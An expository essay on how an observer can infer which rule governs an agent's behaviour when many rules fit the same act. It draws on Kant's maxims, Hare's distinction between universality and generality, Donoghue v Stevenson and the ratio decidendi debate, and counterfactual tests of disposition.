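# Inferring an agent's governing rule from its behaviour when many rules fit

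## The problem and the terms needed to state it

People often infer a rule from behaviour. A child learns when to shake hands by watching adults, and a lawyer reads a judge's past decisions to advise a client about the next one. The inference is uncertain because any stretch of behaviour fits many rules, which can require different actions in cases nobody has seen. The problem arises in moral philosophy, law, the psychology of learning, and the branch of computer science concerned with recovering an agent's goals from its actions.

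Suppose that a poor parent steals medicine to save a child's life, having no money to buy it. A reader sent a case like this to the website AskPhilosophers as a puzzle about Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on a maxim (his term for the principle on which a person acts) that they could will as a law for everyone. The reader noticed that the theft fits at least two maxims, one allowing theft in general and one allowing it only to save lives when there is no other option, and asked which of them the parent should test. The philosopher Brink (2011) wrote a reply. With two more rules added, the list of rules that fit the theft looks like this:

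- Steal when it is useful, meaning that it does somebody some good, the thief included.
- Steal to help one's family.
- Steal to save a life.
- Steal to save a life when nothing else would save it.

Each rule must end with "and otherwise do not steal". Without that clause the rules would not conflict, since a person who steals whenever it is useful also steals whenever a life depends on it. The clause makes the four rules prescribe different actions in other situations, while they still prescribe the same action in the case of the medicine.

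| Situation | When useful | To help family | To save a life | To save a life, as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: the child will die without medicine that the parent can get only by theft | steal | steal | steal | steal |
| It is raining and somebody has left an umbrella by a door | steal | do not | do not | do not |
| The child wants football boots that the parent cannot afford | steal | steal | do not | do not |
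| A stranger will die without medicine that the parent can get only by theft | steal | do not | steal | steal |
| The child will die without medicine, and a free clinic would supply it | steal | steal | steal | do not |

A rule is a statement of what to do in every case of a certain kind. "Principle" means the same thing, although some philosophers separate the two. The encyclopedia article *Moral Rules and Principles* notes that Ronald Dworkin held that rules can be more specific and less stringent than principles. A candidate rule is any rule consistent with everything observed so far. All four rules are candidates after the theft, and so are many others.

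A rule's extension is the set of cases it covers, which for these rules means the situations in which they call for theft. A rule is more general, and less specific, the wider the range of cases it covers. The life-saving rule covers every case that the last-resort rule covers, and the usefulness rule covers every case that the life-saving rule covers, so these three form a line from specific to general. The family rule does not fit on this line, because it covers the football boots, which the life-saving rule leaves out, and leaves out the stranger, whom the life-saving rule covers. An observer who asks only how general the parent's rule is will therefore miss some differences between the candidates.

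An agent's governing rule is the one that guides its choices, not just one that the choices happen to fit. When the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses about that rule, the evidence underdetermines the answer. More evidence can help. If the parent walks past the free clinic and robs the pharmacy, the observer can reject the last-resort rule. But that is the only row of the table in which the last-resort rule and the life-saving rule predict different choices, and a parent may never face that situation. In that case, the observer wants to know the parent's disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way if certain circumstances arise, whether or not they ever do. For example, a parent can be disposed to take an umbrella left by a door but never come across one.

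### Universality and generality

Generality and universality are different properties of a rule, though discussions of rules often confuse them. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whose work on moral language supplies much of the vocabulary here, distinguished them in *Moral Conflicts* (1978). He defined generality as the opposite of specificity. A universal principle applies to everything of a kind ("for every person and every situation such that...") and contains no names or other terms that pick out individuals. In *Hare's Error*, Gale quotes two rules Hare used as an illustration. One is "Never kill people". The other forbids killing people except in cases of self-defence, adultery and judicial execution. Both are equally universal because neither names anybody, but the first is more general because it has no exceptions.

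*Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992) reports a distinction and an example from an earlier paper of Hare's. The distinction is that generality, unlike universality, comes in degrees. In the example, a British chancellor defends an economic squeeze on the ground that it improves Great Britain's balance of payments. If he would not accept the same reason from another country's chancellor in the same position, the reason depends on a particular country and is not universal. If he would accept it, he can restate it without naming Britain, in terms of any chancellor and that chancellor's own country. Similarly, in the parent's case, "Steal to save Tom" is not universal, but "Steal to save one's own child" is, because it applies to every parent alike, even though it favours one child over all others.

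All four rules about theft are universal, so requiring the parent's principle to be universal eliminates none of them. It also eliminates few other rules, because an observer who wants to keep a rule that covers only Tom can replace his name with a description so detailed that only he meets it. The resulting rule is universal but extremely specific. According to *Moral Rules and Principles*, Kant thought that moral principles had to be quite simple, whereas Hare let them be as detailed as anyone liked, provided their terms were universal.

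Hare did think that people's everyday principles have to be fairly simple, for two reasons he gave in *Moral Conflicts*. Nobody could learn principles beyond some degree of complexity, even in the way people learn skills they cannot put into words. And because no two situations are exactly alike, a principle that guides action has to be unspecific enough to cover many situations that share a few important features. He allowed principles of unlimited specificity only in what he called critical thinking, the slower reflection people use to decide what to do when their everyday principles conflict. These limits count against rules that mention the weather or the colour of the child's hair. They don't help to choose among the four rules in the table, because a person could learn any of them in a minute.

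"General" can also have a third meaning. In *The issue of generality in ethics*, Van der Steen and Musschenga (1992) distinguish universality and generality from general validity, which a statement has if it holds without restriction. "All philosophers are wise" is universal in form but false without some qualification. They then consider someone who thinks killing is wrong except under certain conditions. That person can hold the principle "killing is wrong" and state an exception when one comes up, or can build the exceptions into the principle from the start. They point out that the two formulations are logically equivalent, though only the one without built-in exceptions is highly general. This can make it hard for an observer to tell which principle someone holds. A parent who accepts "do not steal" but sets it aside when a life is at stake may act, in every situation, exactly like a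 parent whose rule contains the exception.

### Fitting a rule, following it, and valuing something

Three questions about the parent are easy to confuse: which rules the conduct fits, which rule guides it, and what the parent values.

Conduct fits a rule if the agent did what somebody following the rule would have done, whatever the agent was thinking. Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, imagined a man who knows all the effects of every action open to him but has never learned or formed a principle. After the man makes a choice, somebody asks which effects led him to it. He might answer that he has no reasons to give, that he just felt like it and might decide differently another time. Or he might answer that he was deliberately seeking certain effects and avoiding others. Hare argued that by giving the second answer the man shows he has started to act on a principle, because to choose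 effects for being of a certain kind is to begin treating effects of that kind as ones to choose. An onlooker sees the same choice in both cases, and the same rules fit it, but a rule guides the man only in the second.

An agent can also follow a rule without being able to state it. Hare gives the examples of drivers who know what to do in a situation and trappers who know where to set a trap, but who cannot say what principle they are following. A parent who shrugs when asked for a reason may still have a definite rule.

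Brink similarly treats an agent's maxim as a psychological fact that depends on what she is aiming at and what guides her. Neither the broadest description of the act nor the narrowest is automatically her maxim. His example of the narrowest is a parent stealing ten dollars on a Wednesday to feed a blonde six-year-old. On this view, there can be a right answer about which rule guides the parent even when the theft alone does not reveal it. Brink looks for it in what the parent would have done if the facts had been different.

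What someone values is what they care about, and this can differ between people who follow the same rule. For example, two parents might both steal only to save a life and only as a last resort. One cares about the lives, while the other belongs to a faith that permits theft only in those circumstances and cares above all about obeying it. They would commit the same thefts unless the faith changed its teaching.

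Agents with the same values can also follow different rules, because they believe different things about what works. Two parents may both care about their child's survival more than anything else, and care equally. One has found that looking for a lawful source of medicine wastes time, and so steals it whenever a life is in danger. The other has found that stolen medicine is often the wrong medicine, and so steals it only when everything else has failed.

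### Conduct as evidence of principle

Hare opens *The Language of Morals* with the claim that conduct is the surest guide to a person's moral principles. This is appealing because anyone can profess a principle and ignore it when it becomes inconvenient. Hare also had a theoretical reason, based on his account of moral words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that a judgement that a person ought to do something entails an imperative, roughly "let that person do it". Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, quotes his further claim that nobody can sincerely assent to a command addressed to themselves without carrying it out when the occasion comes, if they are physically and psychologically able. People who sincerely accept a principle will therefore act on it when they can. A decade later, Hare (1963) put the point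 more loosely, saying that someone who wholeheartedly accepts a moral rule is likely to live differently as well as talk differently.

The argument is that if the parent sincerely holds a principle, the parent will do what it requires when the occasion arises and the parent is able. An observer has to reason in the other direction, from action to principle, and can conclude less. If the parent fails to do what a principle requires, the observer has grounds for thinking that the parent does not hold it. If the parent does what it requires, the observer learns only that the principle is still a candidate, along with every other principle that required or allowed the same act. Hare may well be right that conduct is better evidence than talk, but conduct alone can still leave four rules that fit.

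An observer may not be able to rule out a principle even when the agent breaks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the usual objection to Hare, which is that people often fail to do what they think they ought to do. Hare first replied that such people may be psychologically unable to act, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense. Either reply saves the theory but makes it harder to use, because an observer who sees a principle broken must find out whether the agent was able to follow it and was using "ought" in its full sense.

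Hare's later work adds the difficulty that a person can break a rule while still accepting it. In *Moral Conflicts* he describes smuggling a young woman through the Berlin Wall in his luggage and lying to the guards about what is in the trunk. He is certain that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty as he does it. He concludes that in a sense he still thinks he ought not to be lying, and adds that he would be a morally worse man without the guilt. By the same reasoning, the parent may accept "do not steal" wholeheartedly and still steal the medicine. Guilt would distinguish this parent from one whose rule already contained the exception, but an onlooker who sees only the theft does not see the guilt. Hare's example of how guilt might show is a lie detector, which picks up changes in the electrical properties of the skin.

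A stronger version of the view avoids some of this. Midgley, in *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?*, attributes to Hare the position that a man's moral principles are the universal principles he acts on, which would leave no gap between principle and conduct. She also reports Philippa Foot's reply that somebody might always avoid treading on the lines between paving stones, and expect everyone else to avoid them too, without this being a moral principle. Foot thought that a moral principle must concern human good and harm and have a certain seriousness. Her example bears on the difference between rules and values, because an observer could identify the paving-stone rule correctly and still not know what the walker thinks important. The stronger version also doesn't help with the medicine case, because "the principle the parent acts on" is a useful description only if the observer can already tell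 which of the fitting principles that is.

The parent may not have settled the matter either. Hare describes a learner driver whose instructor has taught the rule "always signal before slowing down or stopping" but has not mentioned emergencies. When a child leaps in front of the car, the driver keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling, and from then on accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies. Hare calls this a spur-of-the-moment decision of principle. Before that decision, the driver's rule did not include the exception, so an observer could not have found it even by watching every earlier lesson. A parent who has never thought about free clinics may likewise have a rule that covers the theft but not yet the last row of the table.

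## How many rules fit one action

The four rules about the stolen medicine are a small sample of the rules that fit the theft. Suppose an observer lists nine facts about a case in which somebody acted, and thinks the person's rule depends on at least one of them. The rule can require or ignore each fact, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Leaving out the one that requires nothing, and so calls for the action in every case, gives 511 rules. All of them fit the action, because the observed case contains all nine facts and so meets any set of requirements made from them.

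The number of candidate rules grows again if a rule can include each fact at more than one level of generality. A dead snail in a drink, for example, is also a dead animal and a harmful substance. With three levels, there are four options for each fact, because a rule can include it in any of three wordings or leave it out. This gives 4⁹ − 1 = 262,143 candidates.

### How a further case removes candidates

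If every rule again ends with "and otherwise do not", a second case can reduce the smaller count of 511. Suppose the person acts again when only seven of the nine facts are present. The observer can then reject every rule that requires either missing fact, because those rules forbade the action. This leaves the 2⁷ − 1 = 127 rules made from the seven shared facts.

Now suppose the person does not act in the second case. The observer can reject the 127 rules that ignore both missing facts, because a person following any of them would have acted, and this leaves 384 rules. The observer has learned that at least one of the two missing facts matters, but not which.

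A positive case (one where the person acts again) therefore eliminates the most rules when it differs most from the original. If the two cases share only one fact, only one rule survives. A negative case that shares only one fact with the original eliminates one rule and leaves 510, since the person could have held back because of any of the eight missing facts. Negative cases are most useful when only one fact has changed, because the rule must then require that fact. An observer who could remove one fact at a time would find the rule after nine further cases. With three levels of generality it would take eighteen, because each fact then has four options, and two well-chosen changes are enough to decide among them. Observers outside a laboratory seldom get to choose their cases like this.

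These counts also assume that a rule is a list of requirements, all of which a case must meet. Many ordinary rules contain an "or". If every way of sorting the 512 possible cases into "act" and "do not act" counts as a rule, then 2⁵¹¹ rules fit the first observation, a number with 154 digits. Each new case halves the number but doesn't help predict unseen cases, because for any unseen case exactly half of the surviving rules call for action and the other half forbid it. Most of these rules are very artificial, like "quaddition", an invented operation that agrees with addition only for small numbers. To predict anything, the observer needs grounds for favouring some rules over others, for example by giving them different probabilities.

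### Degree and direction

Mayes points out in *Because*, a textbook on everyday reasoning, that principles fitting the same conduct can differ both in how general they are and in which features they generalise. In one example, Simon buys a rat terrier to deal with vermin. His purchase fits the principle that people with rodents get a pet that kills rodents. It also fits the more general principle that people with pests of any sort get something to eliminate the pests, and the still more general one that people with any goal get something that will achieve it. But it fits the principle that a person with a problem buys a dog, too. This principle widens "vermin" to every problem while keeping the remedy a dog, so it implies that a man with a leaking roof will buy a dog, and it doesn't fit a woman who gets a cat to catch mice.

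Mayes calls the dog principle stupid because nobody in their right mind tries to solve every problem by buying a dog. That is a good reason to reject the principle, but it comes from knowing about people in general, and nothing about Simon's purchase counts against the principle.

Two rules can also differ in direction when neither is clearly more general, like the family and life-saving rules about theft. In another of Mayes's examples, Margie plays reggae whenever a certain friend visits. She may love reggae, or she may not like it at all and play it because she assumes from the friend's dreadlocks that the friend likes it.

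Mayes also gives criteria for choosing a principle when nobody can ask the reasoner. The principle should be more general than the particular reason and conclusion, but not so general that no reasonable person would assert it. If several principles meet these criteria, Mayes chooses the most reliable one. Mayes acknowledges that the aim is to make the best sense of a piece of reasoning, not to discover which principle the reasoner used. Someone who reasons badly may be following a principle that the criteria exclude.

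### A snail in a bottle

Lawyers have long argued about this problem, because in common-law countries a court's decision binds lower courts in later cases. They call the binding part the *ratio decidendi*, Latin for "reason for deciding". The decision is the observed act, and the lawyer has to work out what rule it stands for. A much-discussed example is *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a Scottish appeal decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

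In August 1928 May Donoghue went to a café in Paisley with a friend, who ordered her ice cream and a bottle of ginger beer. The café owner poured some of the ginger beer over the ice cream, and she drank part of it. When her friend poured out the rest, a decomposed snail floated out. The bottle was made of dark glass and had a metal cap, so nobody could have seen the snail before then. Donoghue said that she suffered shock and severe gastro-enteritis, and she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for £500. She had no contract with him, and his lawyers argued that without one a manufacturer owed a consumer no duty of care, unless the product was dangerous in itself or the manufacturer knew it was dangerous.

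The judges decided by three to two that Stevenson owed her a duty to take reasonable care, if her allegations were true. Nobody found out whether they were, because one of the parties died before trial. Lücke (1989), in *Ratio Decidendi*, notes that this doesn't affect the precedent, which depends on the facts the judges took as established.

The table lists nine features of the case, each in three wordings. A rule can use one wording from each row or leave the row out, which gives the 262,143 candidates counted above.

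| Feature | Narrow | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | a maker of fizzy drinks | a manufacturer | anyone who makes or repairs goods |
| Product | ginger beer | food or drink | any goods |
| What was wrong | a dead snail | a dead animal | anything harmful |
| Packaging | a capped bottle of dark glass | any sealed container | any form meant to reach the user unchanged |
| Chance of checking | nobody could see inside | nobody on the way could examine the contents | nobody on the way was likely to examine them |
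| Fault | letting snails reach the empty bottles | carelessness in preparing the product | carelessness of any kind |
| How the user got it | a friend bought it in a café | somebody else bought it | lawfully, whoever bought it |
| Harm | gastro-enteritis | bodily injury | injury to person or property |
| Place | Paisley | Scotland | Scotland or England |

No judge wanted the rule made from the narrow column. Lücke remarks that a precedent confined to Scottish widows who swallow snails from ginger beer bottles would be of little value. The Scottish court had already rejected similar claims about a dead mouse in ginger beer, and Lord Buckmaster, who dissented, said the only difference was that "a mouse is not a snail". Donoghue's lawyers agreed that the cases were otherwise the same. Both sides left the snail out of the rule, although no further observation had shown that it was irrelevant.

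The three judges in the majority gave different accounts of what mattered. Lord Macmillan said that anyone who makes food or drink for the public as a business owes a duty of care to the people he intends to consume it. Lord Thankerton stressed that Stevenson had deliberately kept anyone from examining or interfering with the drink on its way to the consumer, and so had brought himself into a direct relationship with her. These reasons cover different cases. Thankerton's extends naturally to a sealed tin of cleaning powder, which is outside Macmillan's statement because it isn't food or drink. Macmillan's also covers an unwrapped loaf, which any shopkeeper can examine. The contrast is less sharp in the full judgments, because Macmillan also relied on the sealed bottle as evidence that the manufacturer stayed in control of the drink until somebody opened it.

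The narrower of Lord Atkin's two rules concerns a manufacturer who sells products in a form that shows he means them to reach the consumer as they left him, with no reasonable possibility that anyone will examine them on the way. If he knows that carelessness in preparing them will injure the consumer or the consumer's property, he owes the consumer a duty to take reasonable care. Atkin thought the same liability must exist for ointment, soap and cleaning powder. But the summary at the top of the official law report limits the rule to products intended for human consumption, which excludes soap. The law report therefore contains two different rules for the same decision.

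Atkin's broader rule is known as the neighbour principle. He started from the biblical command to love one's neighbour, which he said becomes a duty in law not to injure one's neighbour. People must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure a neighbour. Neighbours are those "so closely and directly affected" by an act that the person acting ought to have them in mind. The rule is not limited to manufacturers or products, so it applies to careless drivers as well as careless brewers.

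The two dissenting judges also described a broad rule, but as a reason for rejecting the claim. Lord Buckmaster argued that if any such duty existed, it would have to cover every article and everybody who lawfully used it, since food was not special and the difficulty of inspection was irrelevant. He saw no reason to exclude a badly built house, and asked, "If one step, why not fifty?" Lord Tomlin agreed that it was logically impossible to stop sooner, and mentioned a railway accident in France after which, under such a rule, every victim might have sued the maker of a defective axle.

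The neighbour principle and the dissenters' rule are both very general, but neither contains the other. The neighbour principle covers careless driving, which has nothing to do with making goods, but it may leave out some lawful users of goods if their relationship with the manufacturer is not close enough. Atkin would not say whether it would help someone hurt by a defective car, because the first buyer's chance to examine the car might make that relationship too distant.

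Earlier decisions did not settle the disagreement, partly because the judges disagreed about those decisions too. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a driver injured when his mail coach broke down sued the man contracted to maintain it, and lost. Buckmaster took this to show that the manufacturer of any article is not liable to outsiders for careless construction. Atkin took it to show only that the driver could not sue on a contract between other people, because he had not alleged any other duty. Tomlin replied that the driver had plainly alleged negligence. Even an observer who was sure of the outcome could fit many rules to it, because the claim failed and the case differed from Donoghue's in many respects.

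### Goodhart's material facts

*Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* examines four reasons why looking up what the judges said may not reveal the rule behind a decision. The judge may state no rule, one that is too wide, or one that is too narrow, and the judges in an appeal court may state unrelated rules. Lücke gives an extreme example in *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), where the whole judgment was a single sentence finding for the defendants, and lawyers have debated its effect ever since.

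The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed another method in 1930, in *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of A Case*. An interpreter should identify the facts that the judge treated as material and the decision based on them, which together make up the principle of the case. Lücke illustrates the method with one of Goodhart's examples, *Hambrook v Stokes* (1925). A woman died of shock after seeing a car accident that threatened her child, and her husband recovered damages from the careless defendant. On Goodhart's view, whether the same rule covers a bystander who was not the child's mother depends on whether the judge treated the woman's being the mother as material. If the judge did not, the rule covers bystanders as well.

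The judge's opinion settles which of the nine facts the rule requires, and so reduces the 511 candidates in the first count above to one. For cases decided without an opinion, Goodhart would treat every fact in the record as material unless it was immaterial on its face, which produces a much narrower rule. An observer who watches somebody act without explanation is in a similar position. But choosing the narrow rule by default is a convention that suits courts because they can widen the rule later, and it is not evidence that the person who acted had a narrow rule.

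### Stone's objection and the replies

An interpreter can use Goodhart's method to decide which rows of the table to keep, but not which wording to use. J. L. Montrose raised this difficulty in 1957. According to Lücke's account of the debate, Montrose distinguished the particular facts of a case from the classes of fact that appear in a rule. The snail in the bottle is one particular thing, but it might appear in a rule as a harmful drink, a harmful thing for human consumption, a harmful thing for personal use, or a thing capable of any kind of harm.

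In 1959, Julius Stone showed that if a case has several material facts, and a rule can state each of them at several levels of generality, the combinations yield a very large number of candidates for the single rule of the case. A judge who says that the drink was material has not said whether it mattered as ginger beer, as something to swallow, or as goods of any kind. Stone concluded that later judges have "leeways of choice", which he thought was good because it let the law adapt to new circumstances.

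One possible reply is that a judge can choose the wording as well as the facts, as Atkin did when he wrote "products" rather than "ginger beer". But later judges must accept that choice, and Lücke notes that they do not give their predecessors an unlimited right to lay down wide rules. According to Lücke, Goodhart's own answer to Montrose did not address the point, and A. W. B. Simpson's arguments for rejecting Montrose's distinction were inconclusive.

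Lücke's own reply is that the difficulty arises from treating a precedent as a general rule from which judges deduce results. Judges can instead compare the facts of the two cases. A precedent binds a lower court if the new case is similar and supports the same outcome at least as strongly. If a court has awarded damages for the death of a bystander unrelated to the child, a later court must do the same for a mother, whose claim is stronger. If the mother's case came first, a court could extend it to the bystander but would not have to. Neither result depends on how generally anyone describes the mother.

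Lücke also thinks that "material" has two meanings. A fact can help to justify a decision without belonging in the best general rule. In *Barwick v English Joint Stock Bank* (1867), an employee had committed a fraud for his employer's benefit, and the judge who held the employer liable included that benefit in his rule. In 1912 the House of Lords held another employer liable although the employee had cheated for his own gain. Lücke thinks the benefit to the employer strengthened the claim in *Barwick* even though it turned out not to be necessary. This complicates the earlier counts, which allowed a rule only to require a fact or ignore it. A person can also be influenced by a fact but still be prepared to act without it.

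This answers Stone for some pairs of cases, but it is less useful when a new case is stronger in one respect and weaker in another. A car with a defective wheel is more dangerous than a bottle of ginger beer, which favours the injured driver, but a dealer can inspect the car, which favours the manufacturer. To say which claim is stronger overall, a judge must decide how much each factor matters. The ginger beer decision does not settle that, so Lücke's account reduces Stone's leeway without removing it.

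### How a court differs from a single agent

Stone distinguished two meanings of "the rule of the case", and *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process* (1964) takes up the distinction. The descriptive ratio is the reasoning by which the court reached its decision. The prescriptive ratio is the reasoning that later courts must follow. An observer trying to infer a person's governing rule wants something like the descriptive ratio. Lawyers mostly need the prescriptive ratio, which later courts help to decide.

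In 1935 the Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, applied *Donoghue* to a manufacturer of garments. James Edelman reports in *Fundamental Errors in Donoghue v Stevenson?* (Supreme Court of Western Australia, 2014) that the Privy Council took Atkin's narrower rule as the ratio and considered that Macmillan and Thankerton had agreed with him on it. The new case involved clothing instead of drink, a claimant who had a contract with the shop, and events in South Australia. If the rule must account for both decisions, those three differences alone reduce the 262,143 candidates in the table to 16,383.

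But the later judges may have been extending the rule rather than reporting what it had always been. Lücke argues that nobody should take a judge's statement of when there is liability to imply that there is none in other cases. If the 1932 rule about food and drink had no "and otherwise do not" clause, the Privy Council could add liability for garments without contradicting it. Courts were still revising the general law of negligence many decades later. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports a UK Supreme Court decision that it is a mistake to apply to all negligence claims a test under which courts impose a duty only where they think it fair, just and reasonable.

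A court's decision may also have no single governing rule behind it. The three judges in the *Donoghue* majority could each have voted for the same outcome on a different ground, and a later court that chose a narrow reading of the case might have made that reading the law. A person can be undecided too, like Hare's learner driver before the emergency. But if a person already has a settled disposition towards cases that have not come up, an observer's later choice of rule cannot change it. For example, if the parent who stole the medicine would have walked past a free clinic to do it, an observer who settles on the last-resort rule is wrong.

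## Testing rules by what the agent would do in other cases

When several rules fit an action, an observer can narrow them down with a counterfactual test. The observer picks a case that did not happen, for which the rules predict different actions, and asks what the agent would do there. The observer can then reject any rule that predicted something else.

Brink applied the test to a mother who steals money to feed her child, asking whether she would steal the money in any case, whether she would steal food instead if there were any, and whether she would feed the child innocently if she could, by going to a soup kitchen or picking berries. If she would have stolen even with a well-fed child, Brink thought, her maxim is closer to theft, or theft for profit. If she would steal only to feed her children, and only when she had no better option, her maxim is something like that.

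The same kind of question separates the four rules about stolen medicine.

| Question about the parent | "Yes" removes | "No" removes |
|---|---|---|
| If the child were well and only wanted football boots, would the parent steal them? | to save a life; to save a life as a last resort | when useful; to help family |
| If a free clinic would supply the medicine, would the parent steal it anyway? | to save a life as a last resort | when useful; to help family; to save a life |
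| If a stranger were dying for lack of medicine, would the parent steal it for the stranger? | to help family | when useful; to save a life; to save a life as a last resort |

Brink's question about food has no row because all four rules allow the parent to take either goods or money. The question would matter if one of the rules were "steal money but never goods".

The order of the questions affects how many the observer needs. The question about boots divides the four rules evenly, so one more question is always enough. The observer asks about the stranger if the answer was yes, and about the clinic if it was no. An observer who starts with the clinic may need three questions, because "yes" removes only one rule. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have formal methods for choosing informative cases.

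The answers can also eliminate every rule on the list. A parent who would steal the boots but would get the medicine from the clinic fits none of the four rules. Perhaps this parent steals whatever the family cannot get for free. The observer has then learned that the list was incomplete, which the original theft alone could not have shown.

However, Brink's questions are about what is true of the mother, and describing a soup kitchen does not show whether she would go there. To find out, the observer has to wait for a similar case, set one up, ask her, or guess from what other people do.

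### Kant's shopkeeper

The best-known example of one act that fits two maxims comes from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child. According to Mandle's *Maxims* (2023), he might do this because he is fond of his customers, wants a reputation that will help his business, or is committed to honesty. Kant dismissed fondness as implausible and said that this shopkeeper acted from self-interest, but Mandle points out that Kant stipulated this answer. Kant held that nobody observes a maxim directly, and that people cannot be certain even of their own.

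Mandle proposes that a maxim is a causal law that applies to only one agent. Causal laws have implications for cases that did not happen. A river's current that carried a ship downstream would also have carried it if the ship had been red or had one more sailor aboard. Likewise, if the shopkeeper was responsible for the child getting a fair price, he would also have charged a fair price if the child had been taller, had come five minutes later or had bought something else.

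None of those changes distinguishes honesty from self-interest, because an honest shopkeeper and a self-interested one would charge a fair price in every case. To tell them apart, we need a case where the shopkeeper is confident that overcharging would never damage his business. Mandle compares this to giving him the Ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible in Plato's *Republic*. An honest shopkeeper would still charge the fair price, but a merely prudent one would have no reason to. The test depends on what he believes, because if overcharging were safe but he feared being found out, he would charge the fair price whether he was honest or merely prudent.

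An unexpected answer can be hard to interpret. When a ship at anchor does not drift with the current, people add a condition to the law that floating objects drift rather than reject it. Similarly, if the shopkeeper overcharges a child in a week when he is close to bankruptcy, an observer could conclude that he was never honest, or that his rule was "charge fairly unless the business is about to fail". Mandle adds that people have many maxims and must rank them when they conflict. The shopkeeper may still have a maxim of honesty but rank his livelihood above it.

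Mandle compares evidence about maxims to evidence about laws of nature, since any finite set of observations fits indefinitely many of them. An observer can still become more confident. Fair prices in many different circumstances support the honest maxim, especially where the shopkeeper thought his reputation was safe.

### Which description of the act matters

A difficulty with any such test is deciding what the agent did. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man moving his arm up and down. In doing so, he is also pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people in a villa, and killing a group of war criminals. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, uses the example to show that one action has many true descriptions, which can differ in moral importance.

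O'Neill had worked on this problem since the 1960s. *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2014), a chapter of her book *Acting on Principle*, explains why it is serious for Kant. Many principles cover any one act, so testing them settles whether to do the act only if they all pass or all fail, which is unusual. Otherwise, someone must first decide which principle to test.

Anscombe wanted to know which description of an act is relevant to judging it, while an observer of a man pumping poisoned water into a house wants to know which description guided him. Asking what the man would have done in other cases helps answer the observer's question. If he would also have pumped clean water, the poison was probably not his reason, and he may simply have been doing his job. If he would not have pumped poisoned water to a villa full of tourists, it mattered to him who was inside. But his answers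 would not show which description a judge or a moral philosopher ought to use.

Some Kantians have tried to solve the problem of judgement by describing what a trained moral agent notices. Barbara Herman proposed that people learn "rules of moral salience" in childhood, which alert them to features of a situation that may need moral justification. O'Neill doubts that this is enough, because it doesn't explain how to tell whether the rules pick out the right features. The rules would also be of limited use to an observer, since an agent may have learned to notice the wrong things.

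A standard format for maxims at least helps the observer decide what to vary. Kahn (2024), in *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types*, reports that John Rawls gave every maxim four parts: an action, the circumstances, a purpose and any exceptions. An observer of the parent can vary the action by making cash available instead of medicine, the circumstances by making the illness mild, and the purpose by making the patient a stranger, and can check for an exception by opening a clinic. The difficulty from the snail case remains, because each part can be worded narrowly or broadly.

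O'Neill's solution is to look for the principle that organises the agent's smaller decisions. Birondo, in *Kantian Reasons for Reasons*, explains this with O'Neill's example of a host who makes coffee for a new visitor. The host has specific intentions about the cup and the coffee, but they all serve the aim of making the visitor feel welcome, and that aim is the maxim. This suggests that we can identify a maxim by finding what stays fixed while the details change to serve it. If the visitor prefers tea, for example, the host will make tea, still with the aim of making the visitor feel welcome.

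This test does not always give a single answer. The host's aim of welcoming visitors may serve a wish to be liked, which would also stay fixed if the host moved on from visitors to colleagues. McCarty (2015), in *Maxims of Action*, argues that Kant did not reserve the word "maxim" for the most general principle. Kant imagined a man whose maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means. The man is holding a deposit that nobody can prove was made, because its owner has died. He derives a narrower maxim of denying such deposits, and McCarty points out that Kant tests the narrower one. An agent can therefore have both maxims, and finding one does not rule out the other.

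O'Neill also changed her mind about whether people know their own maxims. In a 1980 essay, reprinted in shortened form as *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* (2004), she wrote that anyone who acts intentionally has a maxim and can state it on reflection. She warned readers to look to the real intention, "not to some prettified version that one may avow". According to Birondo, she later became uncomfortable with calling maxims intentions, because a maxim can be hidden from the person who has it.

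### Maxims as dispositions

If people can have maxims without knowing it, having a maxim can't mean having a sentence in mind. On another account, it means being disposed to treat a certain kind of situation as a reason to act, and therefore to act when it arises. A parent whose maxim is to steal to save a life would treat danger to anyone's life as a reason to steal. The parent doesn't need to think about the maxim to act on it. The thought "my child will die without this" is enough, and the maxim explains why that thought leads the parent to steal.

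Birondo defends the similar idea that maxims are reasons for reasons. He is replying to Rüdiger Bittner, who described a speaker who enters a lecture room, sees a long-lost friend in the audience and greets her at once. Bittner argued that the speaker formed no intention to greet her, so holding a maxim cannot be a matter of having an intention. Birondo answers that the speaker could have had a general, long-standing intention, such as to express feelings openly within the limits of custom. He cites Michael Bratman's example of someone who catches a ball without deciding to, but still acts on a general policy of self-protection.

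The dispositional account suits the counterfactual test because dispositions extend to cases that never arise. But it also shows how the test can mislead, since somebody can treat a situation as a reason and still not act because another reason is stronger. *Character and Consistency*, a chapter from a book by the philosopher John Doris, discusses a person who is friendly but so shy that the friendliness never shows. Philosophers call this masking. Doris responds that anyone who credits this person with friendliness, despite repeated failures to act in a friendly way, has the burden of proof. This is a sensible policy, but an observer who follows it will sometimes reject a disposition that the agent really has.

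### What depends on the level of generality

Derek Parfit's mixed-maxims objection to Kant shows why the breadth of a maxim matters. A maxim is mixed if people can act on it both rightly and wrongly (Hoesch and Sticker 2021, *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*). An egoist whose maxim is "Do whatever would be best for me" will sometimes pay debts and sometimes steal. If Kant's test condemns the maxim, it seems to condemn paying the debts too, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that moral philosophers should stop using maxims in the sense of policies and instead assess an act under a description of its morally relevant features.

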